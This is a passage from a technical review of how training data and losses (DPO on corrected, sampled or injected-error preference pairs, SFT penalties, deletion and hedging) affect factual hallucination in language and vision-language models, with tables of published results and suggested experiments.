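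The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. The damage came later. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly at the early stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes. On the facts it had known best, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Across all training sets, a straight line fitted the results well:

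$$
\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u
$$

Here $k$ is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and $u$ is the same for unknown examples. Gekhman and colleagues left DPO to future work. If DPO behaves similarly, the model would learn few unknown corrections in a short run, so they would do little harm or good.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer models, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

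Kaplan and colleagues found that training a model on invented places reduced its accuracy on real places more when the invented names resembled real ones. They assigned each invented place to a real country. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random identifiers. With 10,000 invented facts, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points for the realistic names and 2.1 for the identifiers. With a million, it fell by 39 points for the realistic names and no more than 4 for the identifiers, although the model learned both sets completely. Names that mixed real and random parts caused losses in between. These results are evidence against the explanation that training simply taught the model to answer whether or not it knows, because any unknown fact should then do the same damage.

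They explain this by treating the model's memory as a table in which similar subjects share storage. Let $k_j$ be the model's internal representation of the subject in the new fact, $k_h$ that of another subject, and $u_y$ the direction in which the model's output must point to produce the answer $y$. Learning the new fact with answer $a$ changes the other subject's score for $y$ by

$$
\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle
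$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are, and it is large for Bergadena and Milan.

For a corrected pair, DPO replaces $u_a - \bar u$ with $u_c - u_f$, the direction from the false word to the correct one. The interference therefore remains, and lowering the probability of the false claim adds to it. If the model correctly remembers that another immigration lawyer was born in 1941, training on the Wildes pair makes that year less likely for him too. Biographies are full of ordinary names, so they resemble the harmful condition in the experiment more than the harmless one. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding, that the words of a newly learned answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

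Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2 by penalizing the KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of a frozen copy. The model still learned almost as many new facts. The penalty also worked on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, where it cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. A developer could add the same penalty to DPO.

These tests cover only questions the model could answer before training, so they show how it loses facts but not whether it guesses more often about people it never knew. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Stick to What You Know*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on three sets of answers to the same prompts, in which the model could recall all, half or none of the factual claims. Each set also contained 302 refusals. They then asked for 500 biographies and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

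| Known claims in training answers | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one trained entirely on known claims learned to refuse often. This supports the idea that unknown claims teach a model to guess. When the other training answers state facts the model can't recall, the refusals no longer separate what it knows from what it doesn't. This explanation is compatible with interference, which could destroy known facts while guessing produces new false ones. Part of the top row's higher accuracy comes from refusing the hardest biographies. Going from 50% to 0% known claims made almost no difference, unlike in the 2024 result, where the effect was linear.

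### PRISM: a penalty inside fact spans

If the trouble comes from a few words in each answer, a loss could treat only those words differently. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, do this for supervised fine-tuning. They start from answers that DeepSeek-V3 wrote to real users' prompts, mark the spans that state facts and give each sentence a risk score from 0 (well supported) to 1. A sentence that depends on a riskier one takes over its score. The loss is

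$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t} \alpha_t\,\big[-\log(1-p_t)\big]
$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in fact spans, $p_t$ the probability of the target token and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, 0.1 in the main experiments. The weight $\alpha_t$ equals the risk score if the token lies in a fact span and passes two checks, and is 0 otherwise. The token must already be the model's top choice. It must also remain the top choice after its probability is multiplied by one minus the risk and the other probabilities are scaled up to fill the gap.

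Suppose the target has a probability of 0.90 and its closest rival 0.05. At a risk of 0.5, the target would fall to 0.45 and the rival would rise to 0.275, so the penalty applies. At a risk of 0.7, the rival would overtake the target (0.365 against 0.27), so the penalty does not apply. At a risk of 1, the target's probability would be zero, so the penalty never applies to the claims with the least support.

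PRISM wouldn't prevent a model from learning an unknown correction either, because it restrains confidence in doubtful claims that the model already favors. For Wildes, 1933 isn't the model's top choice, so the penalty doesn't apply while the ordinary loss raises the probability of 1933. The risk score also measures how well a claim is supported, and 1933 is true.

The table gives the average of three factual tests. NOVA is an earlier method that filters the training data, keeping examples whose answers agree with answers sampled from the model 10 times.

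| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | NOVA | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.01 | 74.35 | 74.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.98 | 74.89 | 75.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.47 | 67.15 | 72.91 |

PRISM's gains are between 0.5 and 2.8 points. Two of the three tests give the model five retrieved passages with each question, and the third checks answers against a reference text, so the results provide little evidence about errors of memory. The runs also look noisy. Qwen3-4B's score for following instructions was 53 at $\lambda = 0.01$, 63 at 0.1 and 52 at 0.5.

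Xu and colleagues also tested one version without the model-aware penalty and one without the masking of doubtful facts, which scored 73.84 and 74.33 on the factual average. Both scores are within half a point of ordinary fine-tuning, too close to separate the effects of the two parts. In DPO on a corrected pair, masking the new date would remove the only difference that matters and leave the loss with nothing useful. Masking makes more sense in a fine-tuning stage before DPO, where the model could learn to imitate the rest of the answer without training on the unknown date.

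### Three edits of the same unknown fact

An editor who finds 1941 in the Wildes sentence can replace it, delete it or admit doubt.

| Edit | Chosen answer | Accuracy | Length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | Leon Wildes is an American immigration lawyer, born in 1933. | little change for other people | same | same |
| Delete | Leon Wildes is an American immigration lawyer. | rises | shorter | falls if the model also drops facts it knows |
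| Hedge | Leon Wildes is an American immigration lawyer, but I don't know when he was born. | rises among the claims it still makes | same or longer | falls if the model also hedges facts it knows |

The last three columns are predictions. None of the studies in this section compares all three edits on the same facts, so the evidence for each edit comes from a different experiment.

The closest evidence on replacement comes from the FLAME study. As Gekhman and colleagues summarize it, a model fine-tuned on answers written using retrieved documents became less factual than one fine-tuned on answers the pretrained model wrote by itself. The retrieved documents presumably made the training answers more accurate, but they also added facts the model didn't know. The study used supervised training, where the loss rewards the whole answer, so a replacement pair in DPO should do less harm.

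Deletion has the most evidence. Becker and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what to delete from the training answers. The table shows results on the 500 biographies. The number of unsupported claims is calculated from the other figures.

| Training answers | Refused | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people, unedited | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
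| The same, without claims the model finds improbable | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| The model's own, without claims that fail a fact-check | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Written by people, without claims the model can't recall | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Deleting improbable claims removed about a third of the unsupported claims with almost no loss of supported ones. Deleting everything the model couldn't recall removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, but the model then refused to write half of the biographies. The biographies it did write had about 10 supported claims each, as many as those from the model trained on unedited answers. The lost coverage therefore came from the refusals, and Becker and colleagues found that almost all of these were for people about whom the ordinary model hallucinated. On a broader set of topics, the model also refused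 some well-known ones.

The third row is closest to a corrected pair made by deletion, because the text starts as the model's own. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) describes a similar method. It removes the false statements from biographies written by a pretrained model and trains the model on what is left. In mathematics and code, where later steps depend on earlier ones, it replaces everything from the first error onward with "Unsure from here". A Llama 3 70B model trained this way on biographies, mathematics, medicine and code got 87% of its statements right, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. But its answers contained about a quarter of what a full answer needed, roughly half as much as after ordinary fine-tuning.

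With DPO, deletion also changes what the model learns from the pair. The chosen and rejected answers first differ after "lawyer", where DPO trains the model to prefer a full stop to a comma. This preference applies to every biography, including those of people whose birth years the model knows.

A hedged correction can leave a question open without giving a false answer. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half of the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers for those facts with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model trained on this set answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. A model trained on the original answers responded to every question and got 43.0% right. As a share of all questions, hedging lowered correct answers from 43% to about 36% and wrong ones from 57% to about 22%. With hedging, longer training did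 not lower accuracy on the answered questions, which was still 61.8% after 50 passes through the training set.

Hedges help only if they mark the claims that are likely to be wrong. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, left every answer intact and trained Llama 3.1 8B to list its uncertain claims at the end. They chose those claims by the probability the model assigned to each. The answers stayed about as helpful and accurate as before, but the lists separated false claims from true ones with a balanced accuracy of 50% to 55%, where chance is 50%. Even the best cutoff on the same probabilities would have reached only about 62%.

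### Testing what the model knows before editing

The choice of edit should therefore depend on whether the model knows the fact. Several of these methods test whether it does, but all use the result for supervised fine-tuning.

Becker and colleagues turn each claim into five differently worded questions and sample two answers to each. They count the claim as known if at least two questions get a correct answer and at most two get a contradicting one. By this test, Qwen3-4B knew 79.4% of the factual claims in its training data. Gekhman and colleagues count a fact as at least weakly known if even one of the 170 answers is right.

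The two rules classify Wildes's birth year differently. A model that guesses evenly among 20 years will almost certainly give 1933 at least once in 160 random answers, so Gekhman and colleagues' rule would class the year as weakly known. Becker and colleagues' rule would class it as unknown, because the model would also give a wrong year in response to nearly every question. Becker and colleagues' stricter rule is better for dates and numbers, where a guess is often right by luck.

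It makes the opposite mistake more often with Curie. Suppose the model favors "Physics" over "Chemistry" by 2 to 1 when a question mentions 1903 and the other winners. Becker and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens those odds to 4 to 1, so each answer is right 80% of the time. There is then about a 75% chance that no more than two of the five questions draw at least one wrong answer. The other 25% of the time, the editor would delete or hedge a fact that the model usually gets right.

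Deleting such half-known facts removes the most useful corrections. When Gekhman and colleagues trained separate models on facts of each kind, the best overall result came from facts that the model's most probable answer got right under some prompts but not others. Training on these raised accuracy on similar test facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training only on facts the model always got right. The Curie correction belongs in this group, and replacing "Chemistry" with "Physics" is the right edit. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) gives each fact a graded score instead of drawing a sharp boundary. The score sets how strongly the model trains on the fact, and the method has the model express uncertainty when the score is too low.

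Whether to delete Wildes's birth year or hedge depends on the prompt. A short biography reads well without a birth year, but if the user asked when he was born, deleting it leaves no answer, so the chosen response should admit that the model doesn't know. The test takes less compute for corrected pairs than for the whole training set that Becker and colleagues processed, because the developer only has to question the model about the claims that the fact-checker refuted.

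## Corrected pairs compared with sampled and injected-error pairs

A fair comparison of the three kinds of pair would train the same model on the same prompts with the same loss and vary only how the pairs are made. None of the comparisons below does this for corrected pairs, because each also changes something else, such as the model that wrote the answers, the loss or the number of pairs.

### Two hundred corrections against 2,200 rankings

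Yu and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from corrections than from rankings. They replaced their corrected pairs with 2,200 human preferences about hallucination from the project behind LLaVA-RLHF, another model that describes images. Annotators on that project had marked the better of two answers without changing either. With only 200 corrected pairs, the model hallucinated in about as many test answers as it did with all 2,200 ranked pairs, and the number of hallucinated segments also fell faster with corrections. Yu and colleagues attribute this to clearer labels and to the direct marking of false words in corrections.

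There are other possible reasons. The corrected pairs contained Muffin's own answers, while the ranked answers came from a project built around a different model and were presumably not Muffin's. If so, the comparison can't separate any benefit of correcting over ranking from any benefit of training a model on its own errors. The two runs probably also used different losses, because dense DPO needs a record of the changed words and ranked pairs don't have one.

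The effects are small too. Training on all 1,400 corrected pairs cleared errors from only 14 more of the 146 test answers than fine-tuning on VQAv2 had. If both runs started from the fine-tuned model, 200 corrections can have produced only part of that gain. A tie between two effects this small is weak evidence about whether rankings need ten times as much data.

Yu and colleagues also compare the finished models, LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V. LLaVA-RLHF was trained with a reward model learned from 10,000 human-labeled pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on 72,000 further examples. It hallucinated in 72.6% of the 146 answers, compared with 55.5% for RLHF-V, but GPT-4 scored it higher for complex reasoning (111.4 against 91.6). The two models are built on different language models and trained with different algorithms, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

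### Results on the same images

Yang and colleagues compare many methods on the 1,004 images of AMBER. HALVA and POVID train on injected errors, with a reference text as the chosen answer and a text containing planted hallucinations as the rejected one. RLAIF-V samples two answers from the model and has a stronger model, LLaVA-Next, judge which has fewer errors. HA-DPO, RLHF-V and HSA-DPO use corrected answers. The table leaves out methods that don't fit one of these three kinds.

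| Starting model | Method | Kind of pair | Examples | Hallucination rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | | | 34.7% | 51.6% |
| | HALVA* | injected | 21,500 | 32.2% | 53.0% |
| | POVID | injected | 17,000 | 34.3% | 51.3% |
| | HA-DPO | corrected, then reworded | 6,000 | 35.6% | 52.1% |
| | RLAIF-V | sampled | 16,000 | 16.2% | 50.4% |
| | OPA-DPO | corrected, after fine-tuning | 4,800 | 11.6% | 47.9% |
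| LLaVA-1.5-13B | none | | | 31.8% | 51.9% |
| | HALVA* | injected | 21,500 | 30.4% | 52.6% |
| | RLHF-V* | corrected | 1,400 | 25.1% | 46.1% |
| | HSA-DPO* | corrected | 8,000 | 13.4% | 47.3% |
| | OPA-DPO | corrected, after fine-tuning | 4,800 | 12.8% | 48.3% |

Yang and colleagues copied the results marked with an asterisk from other papers and measured the rest themselves. They list RLHF-V under LLaVA-1.5-13B, but Yu and colleagues describe training Muffin, so RLHF-V's starting rate may not have been 31.8%.

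Methods that inject errors improved least for the size of their training sets. HALVA had the largest training set in the table but lowered the rate by only 2.5 points at 7B, and POVID barely changed it. This fits the objection that injected errors are not the ones the model makes. But HALVA did better on Object HalBench, where it cut the share of descriptions with an absent object from 55.7% to 41.4%, and it is the only method here that raised coverage by more than a point.

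The kind of pair alone predicts very little. At 7B, results for corrected pairs range from 11.6% to 35.6%, with the sampled result in between. Yang and colleagues' own corrected pairs reached 22.6% without the fine-tuning step and 11.6% with it. They conclude that sampled pairs clearly beat the other two kinds, and RLAIF-V does beat HA-DPO by a wide margin at 7B. But HA-DPO is a poor representative of corrected pairs, because GPT-4 rewrites both answers after the correction.

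The examples column also needs careful reading. OPA-DPO's 4,800 examples are prompts, each with two chosen answers. One of these is the preferred answer from RLAIF-V's own dataset, so part of the corrected method's training signal comes from the sampled method it is compared with. For LLaVA-RLHF, Yang and colleagues give 122,000 examples, which matches neither count in Yu and colleagues' description.

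The OPA-DPO abstract claims an additional reduction of 13.26% on AMBER over the best earlier method. The paper's table gives rates of 16.2% for that method and 11.6% for OPA-DPO, a difference of 4.6 points, or 28% in relative terms. The 13.26% comes from dividing those 4.6 points by the untrained model's rate of 34.7%. The same calculation gives the abstract's 5.39% for Object HalBench, where the rates were 16% and 13%. That difference is nine descriptions out of 300 and could be chance. On MMHal-Bench, RLAIF-V did better than OPA-DPO (38% against 45%), but the difference is about seven answers out of 96.

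### HSA-DPO and the claim about off-policy corrections

HSA-DPO's 13.4% is hard to reconcile with the argument that DPO can't learn from corrected answers unless fine-tuning first makes them likely. Yang and colleagues class its corrections as off-policy, yet it ended within 0.6 points of OPA-DPO, a difference of about six descriptions. When they left out their own fine-tuning step at 13B, their corrected pairs gave 27.5%, more than twice HSA-DPO's rate. They note that this is close to the results of RLHF-V and of mDPO, which compares answers for intact and distorted images, but they don't discuss HSA-DPO's much lower rate.

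HSA-DPO used 8,000 examples and Yang and colleagues used 4,800, but more data alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Without the fine-tuning step, the 13B model's rate slightly worsened, from 25.6% to 27.5%, when the number of examples rose from 2,400 to 4,800. A larger learning rate or longer training in HSA-DPO could explain the gap, since Yang and colleagues' DPO stage changed the model very little. HSA-DPO's edits might also have stayed closer to what the model would write.

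Or the copied figures might describe a model that differs in some other way. POPE, the test of yes-or-no questions about objects, gives a reason to suspect this. Yang and colleagues report accuracy and precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) on its hardest 3,000 questions. POPE asks equally often about present and absent objects, which is enough to work out how often each model says yes to either kind:

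| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Says yes to present objects | Says yes to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9% | 89.1% | 80% | 10% |
| RLAIF-V, 7B | 81.6% | 95.0% | 67% | 4% |
| OPA-DPO, 7B | 82.6% | 95.6% | 68% | 3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 85.5% | 90.3% | 80% | 9% |
| HSA-DPO, 13B* | 84.0% | 80.2% | 90% | 22% |
| OPA-DPO, 13B | 82.6% | 96.3% | 68% | 3% |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO both made the model answer yes less often. HSA-DPO's model answers yes more often than the untrained one and accepts more than twice as many absent objects, yet it supposedly hallucinates far less in descriptions. The method could have caused this, but a different prompt, scoring script or starting model would also produce it.

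HSA-DPO makes it hard to maintain the strong version of the on-policy argument, that such corrections can never be learned, unless its AMBER figure is badly wrong, though it doesn't refute the argument as a whole.

### Fewer errors, fewer objects

A model can hallucinate less by mentioning fewer objects. OPA-DPO's coverage at 7B fell from 51.6% to 47.9%, so the model correctly mentioned about 7% fewer objects than before. If HSA-DPO and RLHF-V started from LLaVA-1.5-13B, their coverage fell by 4.6 and 5.8 points respectively.

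Mentioning fewer objects can't by itself account for most of the improvement. If the 7B model had left out 7% of its objects at random, the share of descriptions with a hallucination would have fallen from 34.7% to about 33%. It fell to 11.6%, so the model must have become selective about which objects it mentions. It could have done this without recognizing objects any better, by leaving out those it was unsure of. That would remove many false objects but also some true ones.

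The POPE figures fit this description. After training, the 7B model wrongly said that 3% of absent objects were present, down from 10%, but it recognized only 68% of the objects that were present, down from 80%, and its overall accuracy fell by two points. Yang and colleagues also describe the trained models as slightly conservative and accept the tradeoff. Leaving a doubtful backpack out of a description does little harm, but someone who asks whether there is a backpack gets a wrong answer more often than before.

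Corrected pairs are not the main cause of the lost coverage. OPA-DPO's loss includes the term that compares answers to an original and a partly masked image, and this term has nothing to do with how the pairs were made. When Yang and colleagues left it out, the results changed as follows:

| Training | Hallucination rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| OPA-DPO, 7B | 11.6% | 47.9% |
| Without the image term, 7B | 15.4% | 50.7% |
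| RLAIF-V, 7B | 16.2% | 50.4% |
| OPA-DPO, 13B | 12.8% | 48.3% |
| Without the image term, 13B | 16.9% | 53.1% |

Without the image term, the 13B model covered more objects than before any training, and its hallucination rate was still about half the original. The 7B model scored almost the same as RLAIF-V on both measures. RLAIF-V has no image term, so this is a fairer comparison of corrected with sampled pairs than the headline one. The corrected method needed less than a third as many prompts, but it also had a fine-tuning stage, used feedback from a stronger model (GPT-4V) and took half of its chosen answers from RLAIF-V's dataset.

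In the rows without the image term, both models got stuck repeating themselves in about one in six descriptions, which could distort either measure.

Low coverage for a corrected method may therefore come from an extra loss term, from editors who delete more than they replace, or from the preference training itself. To tell these apart, a developer would have to record how many edits were deletions, and none of these comparisons includes that count.

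### Planted errors and corrections in clinical summaries

The closest thing to a matched comparison on text uses hospital notes. In *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2023) began with injected errors only. They asked ChatGPT to introduce errors into good reference summaries, adding at most five words, and then ran DPO with the reference as the chosen answer. They used 5,000 training notes and 128 test notes.

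| Model | Training | ROUGE-1 | G-Eval | Medical-term overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Imitation of references | 30.8 | 5.09 | 20.8 |
| GPT-2 | DPO on injected errors | 32.6 | 5.49 | 22.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Imitation of references | 31.9 | 6.35 | 20.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | DPO on injected errors | 33.3 | 6.65 | 22.1 |

The last column is UMLS-F1, which compares the medical terms in a summary with those in the reference. The medical students who ranked the summaries also preferred the DPO versions. The gains are consistent but modest. The study compared DPO only with plain imitation, so we can't tell from it whether other pairs would have done better.

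Its planted "hallucinations" are also an unusual kind of error. The prompt told ChatGPT to add unneeded words from the clinical note to the summary or omit needed ones, so an added phrase usually came from the patient's own record and could be true. The students who checked the edits mostly counted the omissions as harmful. One breakdown of the harmful edits shows no additions, a second shows 14% adding material from the note, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two. Either way, the pairs mainly teach a model to keep essential warnings, and they contain few substitutions like "Chemistry" for "Physics".

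Mishra and colleagues later ran both directions with the same notes and losses, and GPT-2 improved on G-Eval about equally with corrected and injected-error pairs. The overlap scores differ more. The table shows the results with GPT-4 as editor, where ROUGE-L measures the longest word sequence that a summary shares with the reference:

| Model | Pairs | Loss | ROUGE-L | Medical-term overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
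| GPT-2 | none (imitation) | | 34.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-2 | corrected | DPO | 34.3 | 33.6 |
| GPT-2 | corrected | SALT | 37.0 | 34.4 |
| GPT-2 | injected-error | DPO | 37.4 | 34.8 |
| GPT-2 | injected-error | SALT | 38.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | none (imitation) | | 38.0 | 35.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | corrected | DPO | 34.9 | 33.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | corrected | SALT | 34.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | injected-error | DPO | 40.5 | 36.8 |
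| Llama 2 7B | injected-error | SALT | 40.5 | 37.5 |

For Llama 2, corrected pairs lowered both scores by 2.5 to 3.5 points, and injected-error pairs raised both. This is the worst result for corrected pairs in any of these studies. One reason is that both scores measure similarity to reference summaries, which are the chosen answers in injected-error pairs. In corrected pairs, the chosen answer is GPT-4's repair of a weak model's summary, so training on them makes Llama 2's summaries less like the references even if the repairs are good.

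The doctor and medical students who judged the edits preferred GPT-4's corrected summary only 27% of the time, so by their judgment most corrected pairs trained the model to prefer the worse text. They preferred GPT-4's summary with injected errors to the reference only 7% of the time, so the injected-error pairs almost always had the better text as the chosen response.

In one published example, a summary for a patient recovering from heart surgery included the instruction not to drive for about a month. When asked to improve the summary, GPT-3.5 deleted that instruction. The doctor objected, commenting, "Be careful with all kinds of risks." A preference pair that uses this edit as the chosen response rewards leaving out the warning.

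The experiment compares good reference texts with doubtful corrections of a smaller model's answers. It shows how badly corrected pairs can do when the editor and the original answer are both poor, but it doesn't test pairs in which a careful fact-checker corrects the model's own answer.

### Relabeled pairs with planted errors

For F-DPO, Chaduvula and colleagues started from a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual or hallucinated. A language model added false claims to some of the factual answers to make new rejected ones. After balancing, they had 45,000 pairs. They swapped the two answers in any pair where the chosen one was hallucinated and the rejected one was factual.

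Their loss adds a margin of 100 when only the rejected answer is hallucinated. With $\beta = 0.1$, such a pair's weight in the gradient starts at almost 1 instead of 0.50 and stays above 0.50 until the odds of the chosen answer have grown by a factor of $e^{100}$, so in practice the pair keeps affecting the model throughout training. If a corrected pair fixes several errors, the margin would keep the gradient from fading after the model learns only one of the corrections, but it would also remove the limit that this fading places on how far training distorts the model.

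The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini scored an answer below 5 out of 10 on factual accuracy.

| Model | Untrained | DPO | DPO, pairs swapped | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
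| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

Putting the pairs in the right order helped, but ordinary DPO on the reordered pairs left Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B about where they started. The margin made the larger difference in most models. The paper describes consistent improvement in all seven models it tested, although Gemma-2-2B ended at 11.6%, worse than the 9.8% it had before training.

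None of the versions leaves out the planted errors, so their contribution is unknown. None uses corrected pairs either. The study is evidence that correct ordering and a strong push matter, but it shows little about how best to make a pair. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training labels and the test scores, which favors a model that learns to produce what it scores highly. On a sample, GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings. TruthfulQA is a more independent check. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy there at picking the single true answer rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO.

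About 10,000 of the pairs had errors in both responses. Dropping them made three models worse and two slightly better, so they seem to have little overall effect here. But in Yu, Xu and colleagues' experiment with images, keeping the prompts on which every sampled answer failed clearly worsened the results.

Labeling whole answers as factual or hallucinated becomes a problem as answers grow longer. If a model writes biographies of 30 claims and gets each claim right 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 4% of its biographies are entirely true, and a developer would have to sample about 24 on average to find one. Almost every sampled pair would count as hallucinated on both sides, so F-DPO's margin would rarely apply. An editor can make any of those biographies factual by correcting about three claims, if the checker finds them. Scoring the share of true claims, as Tian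 and colleagues did, also avoids the problem, but the chosen biography would usually still contain errors.

### Length

Chen and colleagues keep only sampled pairs whose two responses are within about 10% of each other in length. This filter discards data, and the discarded pairs may include the one with the widest gap in accuracy.

Replacing a wrong fact with the right one keeps the chosen and rejected answers nearly equal in length without any filter, so the model can't learn to use length as a shortcut. Deleting the wrong fact makes the chosen answer shorter. Yu and colleagues' image descriptions averaged 64 words, so removing a seven-word clause from a description of that length would exceed a 10% limit on the length difference. A developer can check for a length bias before training by comparing the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers.

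The clinical studies allow the editing model's summary to be at most five words longer but set no limit on how much shorter it can be. When the planted error is an omission, the rejected summary may well be the shorter one, and DPO could then train the model to favor longer summaries. That would raise scores on metrics that reward completeness, including the G-Eval prompt in these studies, which penalizes missing facts as well as false ones.

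### The missing comparison for long factual answers

No published study appears to use the same prompts, model and loss to compare sampled or injected-error pairs with pairs made from a model's long factual answers and their verified corrections. The closest is LoGU, but it mostly hedges false claims instead of replacing them, so it can't show what a model learns from replaced claims under DPO.

The image and clinical studies don't fill this gap because their inputs contain the correct facts. The edit-based training experiments don't fill it either, because they taught general rules.

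A fairly simple experiment could compare the three kinds of pairs. A developer could sample ten biographies per person, check every claim and use the least accurate biography as the rejected answer for both sampled and corrected pairs. In the sampled run, the chosen answer would be the most accurate of the other nine. In the corrected run, it would be the rejected text with its false claims replaced, so the two runs would differ only in the chosen answer. Injected-error pairs can't share that rejected answer, so they would need a separate run, with errors planted in the most accurate biography to make the rejected one.

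Each run would need its own search for $\beta$ and the learning rate. Two nearly identical texts give much smaller gradients than two separate samples, so a setting that suits sampled pairs could leave the model almost unchanged when it trains on corrected ones. The test should use people who were not in the training data, count true and false claims separately, and record how many biographies the model declines to write. Otherwise a model could score best by learning to say less.
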